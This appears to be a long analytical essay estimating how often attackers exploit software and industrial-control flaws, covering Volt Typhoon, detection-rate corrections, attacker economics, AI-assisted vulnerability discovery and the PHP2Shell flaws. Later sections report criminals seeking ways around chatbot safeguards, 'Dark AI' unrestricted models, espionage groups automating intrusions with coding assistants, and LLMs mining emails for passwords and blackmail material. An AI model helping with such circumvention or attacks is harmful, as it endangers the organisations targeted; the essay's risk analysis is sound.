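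According to CISA, the group typically gets in through a flaw in a router, firewall or other network equipment, steals an administrator's password, and then logs in like a member of staff. It rarely uses malware, relying instead on tools built into Windows, and it deletes selected log entries. CISA says that in some cases it may also have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours.

Once inside, the group does little except explore and make sure it can get back in. At one organisation it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

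One victim was the Littleton Electric Light and Water Department, a small public utility in Massachusetts. ITPro's *300 days under the radar* reports that the intruders had probably been in its network since February 2023. The utility discovered them that November, while installing security products for its industrial systems. Utilities that don't install such products may not find out about an intrusion at all.

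Volt Typhoon kept operating after it became famous. In October 2026, the security team Black Lotus Labs described chains of hacked routers and other devices that the group had used since late 2023 to hide where its connections came from. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the group could build a new chain in less than two minutes, and that an average session lasted about four hours. Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims, but its lead researcher warned against treating them as a complete count. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, said there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find", according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. He doubts that many water utilities will ever be able to check whether they have been compromised.

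The group's purpose is less certain than its access. The US agencies have high confidence that it is preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war, because its targets and behaviour don't fit ordinary spying. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with only medium confidence, as Bamber and Shelley note, and China denies involvement. Whatever the motive, these systems were compromised for years, and a record of damage would not have shown it. A list of exploited flaws would have been only slightly more useful, because it might include the Fortinet flaw that the group probably used against one victim but would not identify the victim.

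### Correcting for missed cases

If we know what share of cases gets detected, we can correct the observed rate:

true rate = observed rate / share detected

Of the 2,203 serious industrial flaws that EmberOT counted, 29, or 1.3%, were on CISA's list of exploited flaws. If the list includes half of the flaws that attackers have used, then attackers have used 58, or 2.6%. If it includes a fifth, they have used 145, or 6.6%.

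Both shares have some support. CISA's list covered at most 47% of the flaws with public evidence of exploitation, and 12 of the 61 flaws seen on VulnCheck's decoys, or about a fifth. Neither figure is specific to industrial products. CISA gives priority to critical infrastructure, which should make its coverage of industrial flaws better than average, but industrial networks have fewer sensors, which should make it worse. A range of about 2% to 7% seems reasonable for the share of industrial flaws exploited, and even at 7% most would be unexploited.

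Dragos's 10% is a share of networks, and a flaw can get onto a list even if only one of its victims notices, so dividing by 10%, which would give 13%, would be a mistake. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of being detected and reported, independently of the others. A flaw used in 20 attacks then has an 88% chance of being reported (1 − 0.9^20), while a flaw used once has a 10% chance. The exploited flaws missing from the lists will mostly be ones that attackers used sparingly against chosen targets. With a 10% chance of detection, the true number of attacks, unlike the number of exploited flaws, would be ten times the reported number.

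The formula also assumes that every recorded case is genuine. Counts based on sensors include some false positives, so they can be too high as well as too low.

### What a quiet record can rule out

The correction doesn't help if nobody has recorded any attacks, since zero divided by any share is still zero. Statisticians often use the rule of three in this situation. If an event didn't happen in n independent trials, a 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n.

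To see why, let p be the probability of the event in each trial. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher value would make it less than 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

A group of 100 controllers online for ten years with no known attack would provide 1,000 device-years of observation, and the rule of three would put the upper bound on the attack rate at 0.3% per device per year. If people would have noticed only a fifth of attacks, the record is equivalent to 200 fully observed device-years, and the bound rises to 1.5%.

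Even 1.5% is too low, because the trials aren't independent. All 100 controllers faced the same few groups capable of attacking them over the same ten years. If none of those groups had a reason to attack in 2019, that explains why no attacks were reported on any of the 100 that year, and the hundredth controller adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

Suppose instead that attacks come only in campaigns, at most one a year, and that each hits 15% of the devices, the upper estimate for American MicroLogix installations in July 2026. Such a campaign would be hard to miss, so ten years without reported exploitation mean ten years without a campaign. The 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of a campaign is then 26% (the rule of three, which is less accurate for so few trials, gives 30%). With the same record, the yearly risk to each device could therefore be as high as 26% × 15%, or about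 4%, which is 13 times the original bound.

More devices wouldn't help much. With 10,000 controllers, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.003%, but there would still have been only ten years in which a campaign could have started. Those years may not even count as ten independent observations, if the same governments had the same reasons for restraint throughout.

The MicroLogix controllers show how badly the simple calculation can fail. If about 650 American installations were online from 2018 to 2025 and nobody attacked any of them, they accumulated 5,200 device-years without an attack. The calculation then puts the upper bound at 0.06% per device per year, or less than one attack every two years for the whole group. But in the last days of July 2026, attackers attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone.

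### Is damage harder to hide?

However, people notice when an attack cuts off their water. The utilities attacked in July 2026 knew because they could no longer control their equipment, and aghuff writes in the personal newsletter *pre positioned* that a defaced control screen is "a self-reporting incident". If attackers had repeatedly caused long blackouts or poisoned a city's water, we would almost certainly have heard about the consequences.

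Suppose, for illustration, that we think there is a 50% chance that a plant was attacked last year, and then we learn that nobody reported an attack. If people report 90% of such attacks, the chance falls to about 9% (0.05 / 0.55). If they report only 10%, it falls only to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95). A lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against destructive attacks but very weak evidence against quiet intrusions.

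The reply is weaker for smaller or subtler damage. Staff can see that a pump has failed without knowing that someone sabotaged it, and Dragos found that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when a malfunction should lead to a cyber investigation. The attackers who overrode safety limits at an American site in the 2026 campaign could have gone unnoticed if nothing had gone wrong there. So a forecaster can take the record of major disasters almost at face value, but should assume that some minor sabotage is missing from the statistics or listed as equipment failure.

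Even a complete record of damage covers only the conditions that existed while it was compiled. If the US agencies are right about Volt Typhoon, the group plans to use its access in a major crisis or conflict with the United States, and there hasn't been one since it broke in. That risk has therefore had no trials so far, and the rule of three gives no upper bound on it.

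## Why do attackers leave so many targets alone?

Attackers have probably used at most 7% of serious industrial flaws, even allowing for cases that nobody noticed. The usual explanation is that attacks take time and money, and most possible attacks wouldn't earn enough to be worth it.

A criminal will make a profit only if

N × s × g > F + (N × c) + P

N is the number of devices the criminal attacks, s is the share of those attacks that succeed, and g is the revenue from each success. F is the fixed cost of finding the flaw and developing an exploit, c is the cost of attacking each device, and P is the expected penalty, which is the chance of arrest multiplied by the cost of an arrest to the criminal.

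A criminal will leave even a profitable target alone if they could earn more by spending the same time on something else.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter version of this condition, defining the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit.

### A worked example

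Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to develop, works on 20% of devices and earns $5 from each of those. These figures are invented and ignore other costs for now. If a product has 5,000 devices online, the exploit works on 1,000 of them and earns $5,000, so the attacker loses $45,000. If the product has a million devices online, the exploit earns $1 million, a profit of $950,000. The attacker breaks even when 50,000 devices are online.

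Many industrial products are far below that. About 1,200 exposed MicroLogix 1400s have outdated firmware, so an attacker targeting them would have to earn more than $200 from each successful attack to profit.

If the development cost falls to $500, attacking the population of 5,000 yields a profit of $4,500, but an attacker with time for only one campaign will still choose the million devices, which yield $999,500. The small population is worth attacking only when labour is no longer scarce, for example because software can run the second campaign without taking up the attacker's time.

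Each device brings in $1 on average, counting the failures, so an attack that takes more than $1 worth of work per device loses money at any scale. An expected penalty matters most for small campaigns. A 1% chance of an arrest that would cost the attacker $1 million is an expected penalty of $10,000, which would wipe out the $4,500 profit but hardly affect the $950,000 one.

Attackers can avoid most of the development cost by buying or renting an exploit. Allodi (2017) infiltrated an underground market for *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* and found exploits priced between $150 and $8,000. Renting seemed to cut attackers' costs drastically. In the example, a developer could recover the $50,000 by charging 100 customers $500 each. But the small population would still not be worth attacking, because the customers together could take only $5,000 from it.

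### Careless users who escape harm

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011), examines why most internet users escape harm although they ignore most security advice. In one survey it cites, 90% of users reused passwords and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as one. Yet estimates suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. Software flaws showed the same pattern. When a researcher disclosed a serious flaw in the internet's domain name servers, which translate website names into addresses, close to half of them were still unpatched, yet practically nothing happened.

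Security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. That is true if a determined attacker studies one victim and looks for the best way in. But there are far too few attackers to do this to everyone, so most of them try the same method on a huge number of people. Florêncio and Herley argue that such an attacker has to pay for all the failures as well as the successes:

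expected profit = (1 − chance that the bank stops the fraud) × (sum over all users of chance of success × gain) − cost of attacking all users

They illustrate this with people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of users do so, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of users, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one user in a million. With $100 in each account, an attacker gets $100 for every million users. Other attackers using the same method will get into the same accounts, so 100 attackers can expect an average of $1 each.

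People with bad passwords benefit from everyone else's better ones, which make attacks unprofitable. They are safe only as long as attackers can't tell whose passwords are bad.

Attackers sometimes ignore a method because an easier one exists. Researchers had shown how to use a stolen European bank card without knowing its PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals had little need for this method, because European shops also accepted American cards, which didn't require a PIN.

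This reasoning applies only partly to exposed devices. Shodan often shows a device's model and firmware version, so an attacker can see in advance where an exploit is likely to work. It's much harder to see which devices would be profitable to attack.

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley calculates how hard it is to find the worthwhile targets. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it, even though doctors have had decades of practice and millions of cases to learn from.

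*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put effort into each victim tend to look for the few whose value is both high and easy to see. A large hospital fits that description better than a small town's pumping station.

### Why one exploit is often enough

Attackers also have little reason to use every flaw in a product. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, assume that attackers won't develop a new exploit while an old one still works well enough. In their model, the number of machines that an exploit can still reach after time t is

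N × θ × e^(−λt)

N is the total number of machines, θ is the share with the flaw, and λ is the rate at which owners patch. The attacker has a large cost at the start, then earns less as owners patch. Eventually, developing another exploit becomes profitable. The attacker will wait longer if the new exploit is expensive, and will develop it sooner if each machine is worth more or if the new flaw opens up many machines that the old exploit couldn't reach.

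An attacker who has a working exploit for one version of a program gains access to no new machines by exploiting a second flaw in that version. The attacker therefore has almost no reason to develop another exploit, however severe the second flaw is.

Attackers may need only one flaw to reach a program's users, which may be a large part of why they ignore so many critical flaws. If a program has 20 critical flaws and attackers use only one, 95% of the flaws go unexploited, but every user who hasn't patched that one can still be a victim.

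Allodi and colleagues tested the model on up to three years of attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. For pairs of attacks on the same computer, they checked whether the later attack used the same flaw, a different flaw in the same version of the program, or a flaw in another version. Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common in every type of software. Even among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. Attackers also preferred flaws that were easy to exploit.

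In the one clear exception, attackers used two different flaws in version 7 of Internet Explorer. This only appears to contradict the model, because the second exploit took almost no extra work to develop. The published exploit code for the two flaws was almost identical, with little more than the variable names changed.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. A single company supplied the data in 2013, and the model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The researchers also couldn't tell which attacks came from the same person. They mention another possible explanation, that very few people can write exploits and those few are busy, but they doubt it because several sellers compete in the underground markets. The two explanations have similar implications for a forecast about AI, since a capable AI system could reduce both the effort and the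 skill that an exploit requires.

Industrial devices are an extreme case. Their owners hardly ever patch, so λ is close to zero and a single good exploit could keep working for years. As a result, the first exploit for a controller is more valuable, but most of the controller's other flaws may never be useful to an attacker.

### What industrial devices lacked

The profit condition explains in general why attackers ignore small populations of devices. To find out which conditions for large-scale attacks industrial devices in particular lacked, Dodson and colleagues studied attacks that had succeeded, including Mirai, WannaCry and the secret mining of cryptocurrency on other people's computers. They listed 14 "enablers" that had made these attacks possible, then checked which of them applied to exposed industrial devices in 2020.

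| Group | Present for industrial devices | Missing or only partly present |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable population | internet connection, large or stable population, slow patching, known flaws | similar hardware and software, spare computing resources, predictable response |
| Attacker incentives | none | financial gain, ideological gain, low cost, low risk of punishment |
| Attacker tools and resources | none | skill to develop exploits, existing tools to adapt, access to buy or take over |

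Industrial devices were vulnerable, but they were too varied for attackers to exploit many at once. The largest group from one manufacturer, Allen-Bradley, had fewer than 10,000 devices online, compared with about 1.2 billion smart devices in people's homes.

Most controllers also had little that a criminal could use. They had too little computing power to mine cryptocurrency and rarely stored personal or financial records. Ransomware would have been awkward, because a device without a screen can't display a ransom demand. The owner might treat the locked controller as broken and replace it, which industrial companies are used to doing.

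A third obstacle was that attackers could not easily predict what a hacked controller would do. Malware that sends spam or attacks websites earns money only while the device's owner doesn't notice it. On a webcam, it is unlikely to affect anything else in the house. A controller is part of a physical system that may be unlike any other, so it is hard to know what extra load on it will do. It could stop a pump and bring an engineer to investigate.

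Test equipment could also cost thousands of dollars, and developing an exploit took a lot of time and specialist knowledge. The police had successfully pursued people behind several attacks on industrial systems, whereas the creators of Mirai avoided jail even after they were convicted. Criminals could extort money from a factory more easily with ordinary ransomware, which could shut down its Windows computers, and often production with them, without attacking a controller.

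This is a convincing account of why criminals weren't interested, but a less convincing test of the model. Dodson and colleagues built their list from successful attacks, so we don't know how many ignored populations had the same enablers. They also knew that attacks on industrial devices were rare before they applied the list to those devices.

They expected criminals to become more interested as industrial devices came to resemble ordinary computers. For example, at least 360 types of device supported the same software, CODESYS, so a flaw in it could affect products from many manufacturers. In a later post on Light Blue Touchpaper, Dodson made a "very hesitant" prediction that industry would change too slowly for this to happen on the scale enthusiasts hoped. The attacks of 2026 didn't depend on industrial devices becoming more like ordinary computers.

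### When disruption is the gain

The profit condition explains criminals much better than it explains governments, activists or people who want to cause harm. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those who target one particular victim. Carlini and colleagues limit their model to attackers who want money, though they note that early internet attacks often had other motives. In 1996, for instance, hackers changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice".

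We can still use the formula if g is whatever a successful attack is worth to the attacker. In the example, a criminal would lose $45,000 by attacking the 5,000 devices. But if a government would pay $100 to disrupt each one, the 1,000 successes would be worth $100,000 to it, twice the cost of the exploit.

Saboteurs would also avoid several of the obstacles that protected industrial devices. They don't need a controller to hold valuable data or have spare computing power, and they don't need to make money from the attack. They may welcome an unpredictable response from the device, and it doesn't matter to them if the owner notices. Even a small number of devices can be an attractive target if they run a rival country's water supply.

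However, extending the formula this way makes it harder to test. We can estimate what a criminal earns from an infected computer, but we can't observe how much a government values turning off a pump. If we infer that value from whether the government attacks, the formula fits either outcome and only helps us list what might change. For a government, g can jump when a conflict begins, while a criminal's takings per device usually change more slowly.

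Even an attack that looks financial can earn the attackers far less than the harm it causes. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, but only about $250,000 went to the Bitcoin address in its ransom demand, or roughly a dollar for each infected computer (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*). The NotPetya malware, which spread a month later, also demanded a ransom but could not unlock the files. Dodson and colleagues conclude that its real purpose was disruption.

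### How one released tool changes the costs

The fixed cost of an attack, F, can fall suddenly if someone publishes a working tool. The Mirai malware spread largely by guessing passwords, and at its peak it controlled an estimated 600,000 devices, which attackers could use to overwhelm websites with traffic. Its author released the source code on a hacking forum, so people who could never have written Mirai could run their own versions or adapt it to other devices. For them, F fell from months of skilled work to the time it took to download the code and get it running.

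Some later attackers didn't want money. In 2017 another programmer used BrickerBot, malware that broke into devices with Mirai's methods and permanently disabled them, supposedly to stop Mirai from spreading. The programmer claimed to have destroyed more than 10 million devices, but that number may be exaggerated.

WannaCry and NotPetya also relied on somebody else's work. Both used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had allegedly developed and a group called Shadow Brokers made public. Dodson and colleagues note that most cybercriminals adapt tools from more skilled people rather than finding and exploiting flaws themselves.

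So a low rate of attack may depend on a few skilled people keeping their tools to themselves. If one of them releases a tool, attacks can increase on many targets at once, even if the devices haven't changed, because the tool saves everyone who downloads it the same work. But the tool has to suit its targets, and Mirai didn't suit most industrial controllers.

### Does AI end the shortage of attackers?

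Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have so far had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable victim and using the same crude attack on millions. Software with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than software with ten million, but not 1,000 times easier, so attacking it has rarely been worth the effort. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, could make it worthwhile by finding simple flaws in thousands of less popular products.

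In the worked example, 200 products with 5,000 devices each would have a million devices in total. An attacker who targeted all of them would lose $9 million at $50,000 per exploit. At $500 per exploit, the attacker would earn $900,000, nearly as much as from the original attack on a single product with a million devices. But if each campaign took one person a week, that person would need almost four years to run all 200. An AI agent that could run the campaigns in parallel would remove that limit as well.

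Murphy and Stone apply the same reasoning to the many organisations they call trailing-edge, which have old software and few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone think many such organisations have escaped attack because there are too few skilled attackers to target them all, partly because software companies pay well for the same skills. Herley calculates that even if there were two million attackers in the world, there would be 1,000 internet users for each one.

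AI could remove this protection by doing most of the work of an attack and by letting people without technical training carry one out. It might also make attackers harder to identify, since investigators often recognise a group by its reused code or working hours. Managers who have gone years without an attack have little reason to spend more on security, so their defences, which may have been adequate when attackers were scarce, could be far too weak once an attack takes almost no effort.

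Mistakes by the AI wouldn't help defenders much. Carlini and colleagues point out that if an LLM reports a nonexistent flaw 10% of the time, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. They focused on easy flaws in obscure software because LLMs were then worse than experts at finding flaws. By April 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, AI systems had become dramatically better at finding and exploiting flaws within a few months.

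The Internet Explorer case is a small piece of evidence that attackers respond when new exploits take less effort. In the work-averse model, an attacker who exploits every available flaw is one for whom new exploits take no effort.

Defenders can use the same systems to find and fix flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has patched. But the organisations that Murphy and Stone worry about benefit least from this. Many older devices have no security team behind them, and some can't be updated at all, according to the same essay on Schneier on Security.

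A stronger objection is that breaking in is only part of the cost of an attack. Herley explains that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Control of an ordinary computer is worth even less. Criminals paid about $100 to $180 for a thousand infected machines in rich countries, or at most 18 cents each. At that price, the 1,000 successes in the small population would bring in $180, which wouldn't cover even a $500 exploit.

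Competition would further reduce what each attacker earns. If ten attackers each spent $500 on the population of 5,000 and shared the $5,000 equally, each would only break even. This limits how many criminals can make a living from cheap exploits, but it does little to protect owners, whose devices might already have been attacked ten times.

Attackers also risk arrest. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that fear of prosecution has probably prevented attacks that would otherwise have been profitable, and that operating from another country doesn't fully protect attackers. They expect AI to help attackers hide at first, but they also expect investigators to develop new methods.

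Herley's prices are more than a decade old, and ransomware has since made it easier to earn money from a break-in. A bank can't reverse a ransom paid in Bitcoin. AI may also help attackers cash out. Carlini and colleagues had LLMs search half a million emails from the bankrupt company Enron. An LLM found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. It also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. The search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, so using an LLM wouldn't yet be profitable for every victim, though the price of using LLMs was falling quickly.

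The objection is therefore strongest for devices that hold nothing a criminal can sell or ransom, such as most industrial controllers, and weaker for small companies with confidential records and poor security. If cheaper attacks lead to more crime, the increase should appear first at those companies.

The difficulty of cashing out gives almost no protection against people who only want to do damage. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that such people used to be held back by the years it takes to learn a dangerous skill, during which most professionals also pick up ethical standards. The essay offers no data on how many people would carry out attacks if they no longer needed the training. We can't estimate that number from past attacks by skilled criminals either, because those exclude people who wanted to cause damage but didn't know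 how.

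## Has AI raised the rate of exploitation so far?

By mid-2026, AI was helping people find far more software flaws, but the number that attackers were known to use had grown only slowly. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws gained 10% more entries in the first half of the year than in the previous six months, and nobody knows how much of that increase was due to AI. In October, researchers used AI to turn two old bugs in PHP, a programming language for websites, into a threat to much of the web, but few successful attacks were known.

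### Flaws that AI helped to find

In July 2026, Garrity tested whether attackers are especially likely to use flaws found with AI. Garrity combined two lists of flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, a list of Anthropic's disclosures and a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, and checked them against VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). Attackers were known to have used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's ratio for all flaws in the first half of the year was 1.4%.

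Only 14 of the 1,061 flaws were exploited, so the estimated rate is imprecise. If we treat the flaws as a random sample, the 95% interval for the true share runs from roughly 0.8% to 2.2%. Attackers could therefore be exploiting AI-found flaws at anywhere from just over half the overall rate to one and a half times that rate.

The 1.4% is also an imperfect comparison, because it is the number of newly exploited flaws of any age divided by the number published in the same six months, while the 1.3% is a share of one fixed group. A closer match is the share of flaws published in 2025 that attackers were known to have used by the end of that year, which was 0.9%. At that rate, we would expect nine or ten exploited flaws among the 1,061. Chance alone would produce 14 or more about 9% of the time, so the difference is only weak evidence that AI-found flaws are more dangerous.

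The difference grows if we exclude flaws that attackers found first. About 256 of VulnCheck's 884 additions in 2025 were flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication. Defenders presumably learned of many of these by investigating attacks, whereas an AI reviewing code finds flaws without an attack. If all 256 were among the roughly 420 exploited flaws with 2025 identifiers, attackers began using only 164 of that year's flaws, or 0.3%, after publication. As long as defenders found all of the 1,061 flaws before attackers did, we would then expect about four of them to be exploited, and fourteen would be far too many to explain by chance.

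AI still might not be the reason. The exploited AI-found flaws were in products such as Windows, Linux and Ghost, a system for publishing websites. Attackers want flaws in widely used software regardless of how they were found, and the 48,000 flaws published in 2025 include many in products too obscure to interest attackers. A fair test would compare AI-found flaws with others in the same products, published in the same months.

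Garrity concludes that the data don't suggest AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited. That may be right, but 14 cases are too few to establish it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 and warned that AI-assisted discovery could let attackers hijack systems, disrupt operations or steal data. In May it launched a public ledger of disclosures and said its AI model, Claude, had produced 23,019 findings. By Garrity's count, 126 of these had become published CVEs by July. Attackers were known to have used one of them, CVE-2026-26980, and had also tried it against VulnCheck's decoys.

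Only one of Claude's 23,019 findings is known to have been exploited, but that count doesn't measure how many are dangerous. Almost all were unpublished, so an attacker would have had to discover the same flaw independently, and outsiders couldn't have matched the attack to the finding. Among the 126 published flaws, the exploited share is 0.8%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 4.4%. That range is too wide to show whether attackers find these flaws more or less attractive than others.

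Garrity sees the gap between 23,019 findings and 126 CVEs as a sign of hype. The ledger had 1,611 entries at its launch and had not grown since, although more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy. But part of the gap may exist because a finding isn't necessarily a confirmed flaw, several findings can describe the same flaw, and developers need time to write a fix before anyone publishes the details. The missed deadlines are harder to explain, unless Anthropic was waiting for developers who were late with their fixes.

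The low number of exploited flaws is ambiguous too, because it could mean that attackers have little use for such flaws or that owners installed the fixes in time. Garrity thinks that, for now, giving defenders access to the most advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

### Flaws that attackers keep secret

An attacker who uses AI to find a flaw has no reason to announce it. If a victim later discovers the attack, the flaw goes on the lists without a note that AI was involved. The 1.3% therefore describes what happens to flaws that mostly defenders found and reported, and we can't use it to estimate how many flaws attackers are finding with the same tools.

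Flaws exploited before publication provide an indirect check. If attackers were finding many new flaws with AI, investigators should be discovering more of these. There were 256 in 2025, an average of 128 per half-year, and about 116 in the first half of 2026, so there was no visible surge.

This is better evidence about attackers who use a new flaw widely than about stealthy groups like Volt Typhoon, which are probably among the best at finding flaws with AI. And a flaw that an attacker found in spring 2026 might not come to light until 2027.

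The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication hardly changed, even though the median time between publication and exploitation became shorter. If AI were writing exploits from newly published flaws within hours, that number should have been the first to rise, so the shorter median may not be a sign that attackers are using AI.

### What criminals say about AI

Experts had forecast large increases in cybercrime from AI, but in 2025 the AI risk researcher Malcolm Murray asked, "Where is all the AI-enabled cybercrime?" Criminals might have been using AI without anyone noticing, they might have tried it and found it unhelpful, or they might have needed more time.

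In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for evidence in CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting an AI to write a program from plain-language requests). They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

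An AI model running on the researchers' own equipment then picked out 2,603 threads (2.7%) as related to vibe coding. Two researchers analysed those and 600 others, half sampled at random and half by topic. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The 2.7% is the share of threads the model picked out, not the share of criminals who use AI or even the share of threads about using AI for crime. About a fifth of the 2,603 threads were unrelated to AI, and many of the success stories in the rest were about legal jobs and hobby projects. The model also mislabeled almost all the threads it marked as showing that AI had changed how people worked or helped them overcome an obstacle. But the researchers had told it to look for vibe coding, so it missed other uses of AI that were far more common. The 97,895 threads are also an odd total to divide by, because a thread could be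 included just for containing the word "model" or "prompt".

From their reading, the researchers found that criminals were using AI mainly in schemes that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. They found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a language model built in.

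People who could already program benefited most. They used AI for generic coding tasks, much as they had used search engines and programming forums. Beginners struggled because they couldn't tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask for, and ready-made attack scripts served them better. When one user explained how to use the Chinese model DeepSeek to disguise malware, another mocked the idea that this was the next generation of malware, joking that it would leave a threat analyst with only an hour of work a day.

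Chatbots sold specifically for crime were disappointing. Sellers advertised these "Dark AI" products as having no safeguards, but most of the discussion was people asking for free access or reporting that the code didn't work. The apparent developers of one product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

### Why AI had changed so little

Hughes and colleagues think that writing code was never the main obstacle for most criminals, who reuse other people's tools. Administration, dealing with customers and cashing out take more of their effort. The difficulty of cashing out fits Herley's point about the shortage of money mules. A chatbot that writes better code therefore saves work on a part of the job that already took them little effort.

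Safeguards seem to have helped as well. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around the restrictions on mainstream models were hard to find and stopped working within days. Open models that they could run themselves didn't have this problem, but were slower and generally much less capable. Hughes and colleagues are otherwise very critical of AI companies' claims, which makes their favourable verdict on safeguards more persuasive. However, safeguards will offer less protection if open models become good enough for these users' purposes.

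The study also found a social reason. Many beginners go to hacking forums as much for company and reputation as for skills, and a chatbot can't provide the company or the reputation. These probably matter less to someone who only wants to do damage.

Hughes and colleagues address the objection that criminals who had success with AI would keep it to themselves. They reply that forum users could gain status and customers by boasting about a method that demonstrably worked. The researchers did see much more evidence of success in areas where AI really was useful. This is a good reply where small-time criminals and sellers of tools are concerned, but the study deliberately leaves out governments and serious organised crime, which don't need to advertise on a forum.

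The answer to Murray's question, then, seems to be that AI didn't much help most criminals break into computers up to the end of 2025. The study doesn't show whether this is still true, because it ended before Project Glasswing and the rapid improvement in AI hacking ability in early 2026. The study also predicts that new technology will spread slowly through the criminal economy, where there is little outside investment and many experiments fail, so it wouldn't be surprising if a new capability took a year or two to become widely used.

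Hughes and colleagues describe two possible scenarios for AI-assisted cybercrime. In "vibercrime", coding assistants make individual criminals more productive and attract some new ones, but the business stays much the same. In the "stand-alone complex", one person can buy a largely automated criminal gang and collect the income. They thought that even talk of vibercrime overstated the disruption so far. If the second scenario arrived, criminals would soon compete for the same infected machines and customers.

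### Intrusions with AI assistance

Most of the striking cases involve governments, which have more money for experiments than forum users do. Anthropic has reported that cyber-espionage groups used coding assistants in their operations. According to Hughes and colleagues, the AI ran widely available open-source tools automatically so that the groups could attack on a larger scale, but it invented no new techniques. Hughes and colleagues also cite a rebuttal suggesting that many of these attempts failed.

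AI could increase the number of successful attacks even if most of its attempts fail. If an AI can make ten times as many attempts for the same amount of human work, an attacker would get five times as many successes even if the success rate fell by half.

Attacks of this kind also wouldn't show up in the figures for exploited flaws. If a group uses five well-known exploits against 30 organisations, and AI then lets it attack 300 with the same exploits, the number of exploited flaws stays at five. VulnCheck's data can show that AI hasn't yet led attackers to exploit many more flaws, but can't rule out that it has led to more attacks using the same ones.

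### PHP2Shell

The most serious test so far came in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. PHP runs on about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the problem. In 2026 a security team called Calif built working exploits with some help from AI.

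*php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) explains the two flaws. If a request runs out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP can keep half-prepared data and use it later. A fatal error can also leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request that it has already released, and the next request then uses that memory. Either flaw can let an attacker without a password run code on the server. Both have a severity score of 9.2.

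Many people feared that attackers with AI would work out an exploit before most sites had the fix. Calif reported the vulnerability to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the two spent months getting fixes to the largest hosting companies before the public release on 21 October. Word leaked a day early. Deniz writes that the official advice was to take websites offline until they had the update. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that organisations around the world scrambled to respond. The internet company Cloudflare set up filters to block the attack and challenged the public to get past them, and somebody succeeded.

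*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, before they were disclosed. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the public release.

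A Dutch research group's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses by the morning of 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Of those addresses, 171 were sending code, not just probing. But there was no known public report of a successful attack on a real victim. Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the statement because it couldn't confirm the connection.

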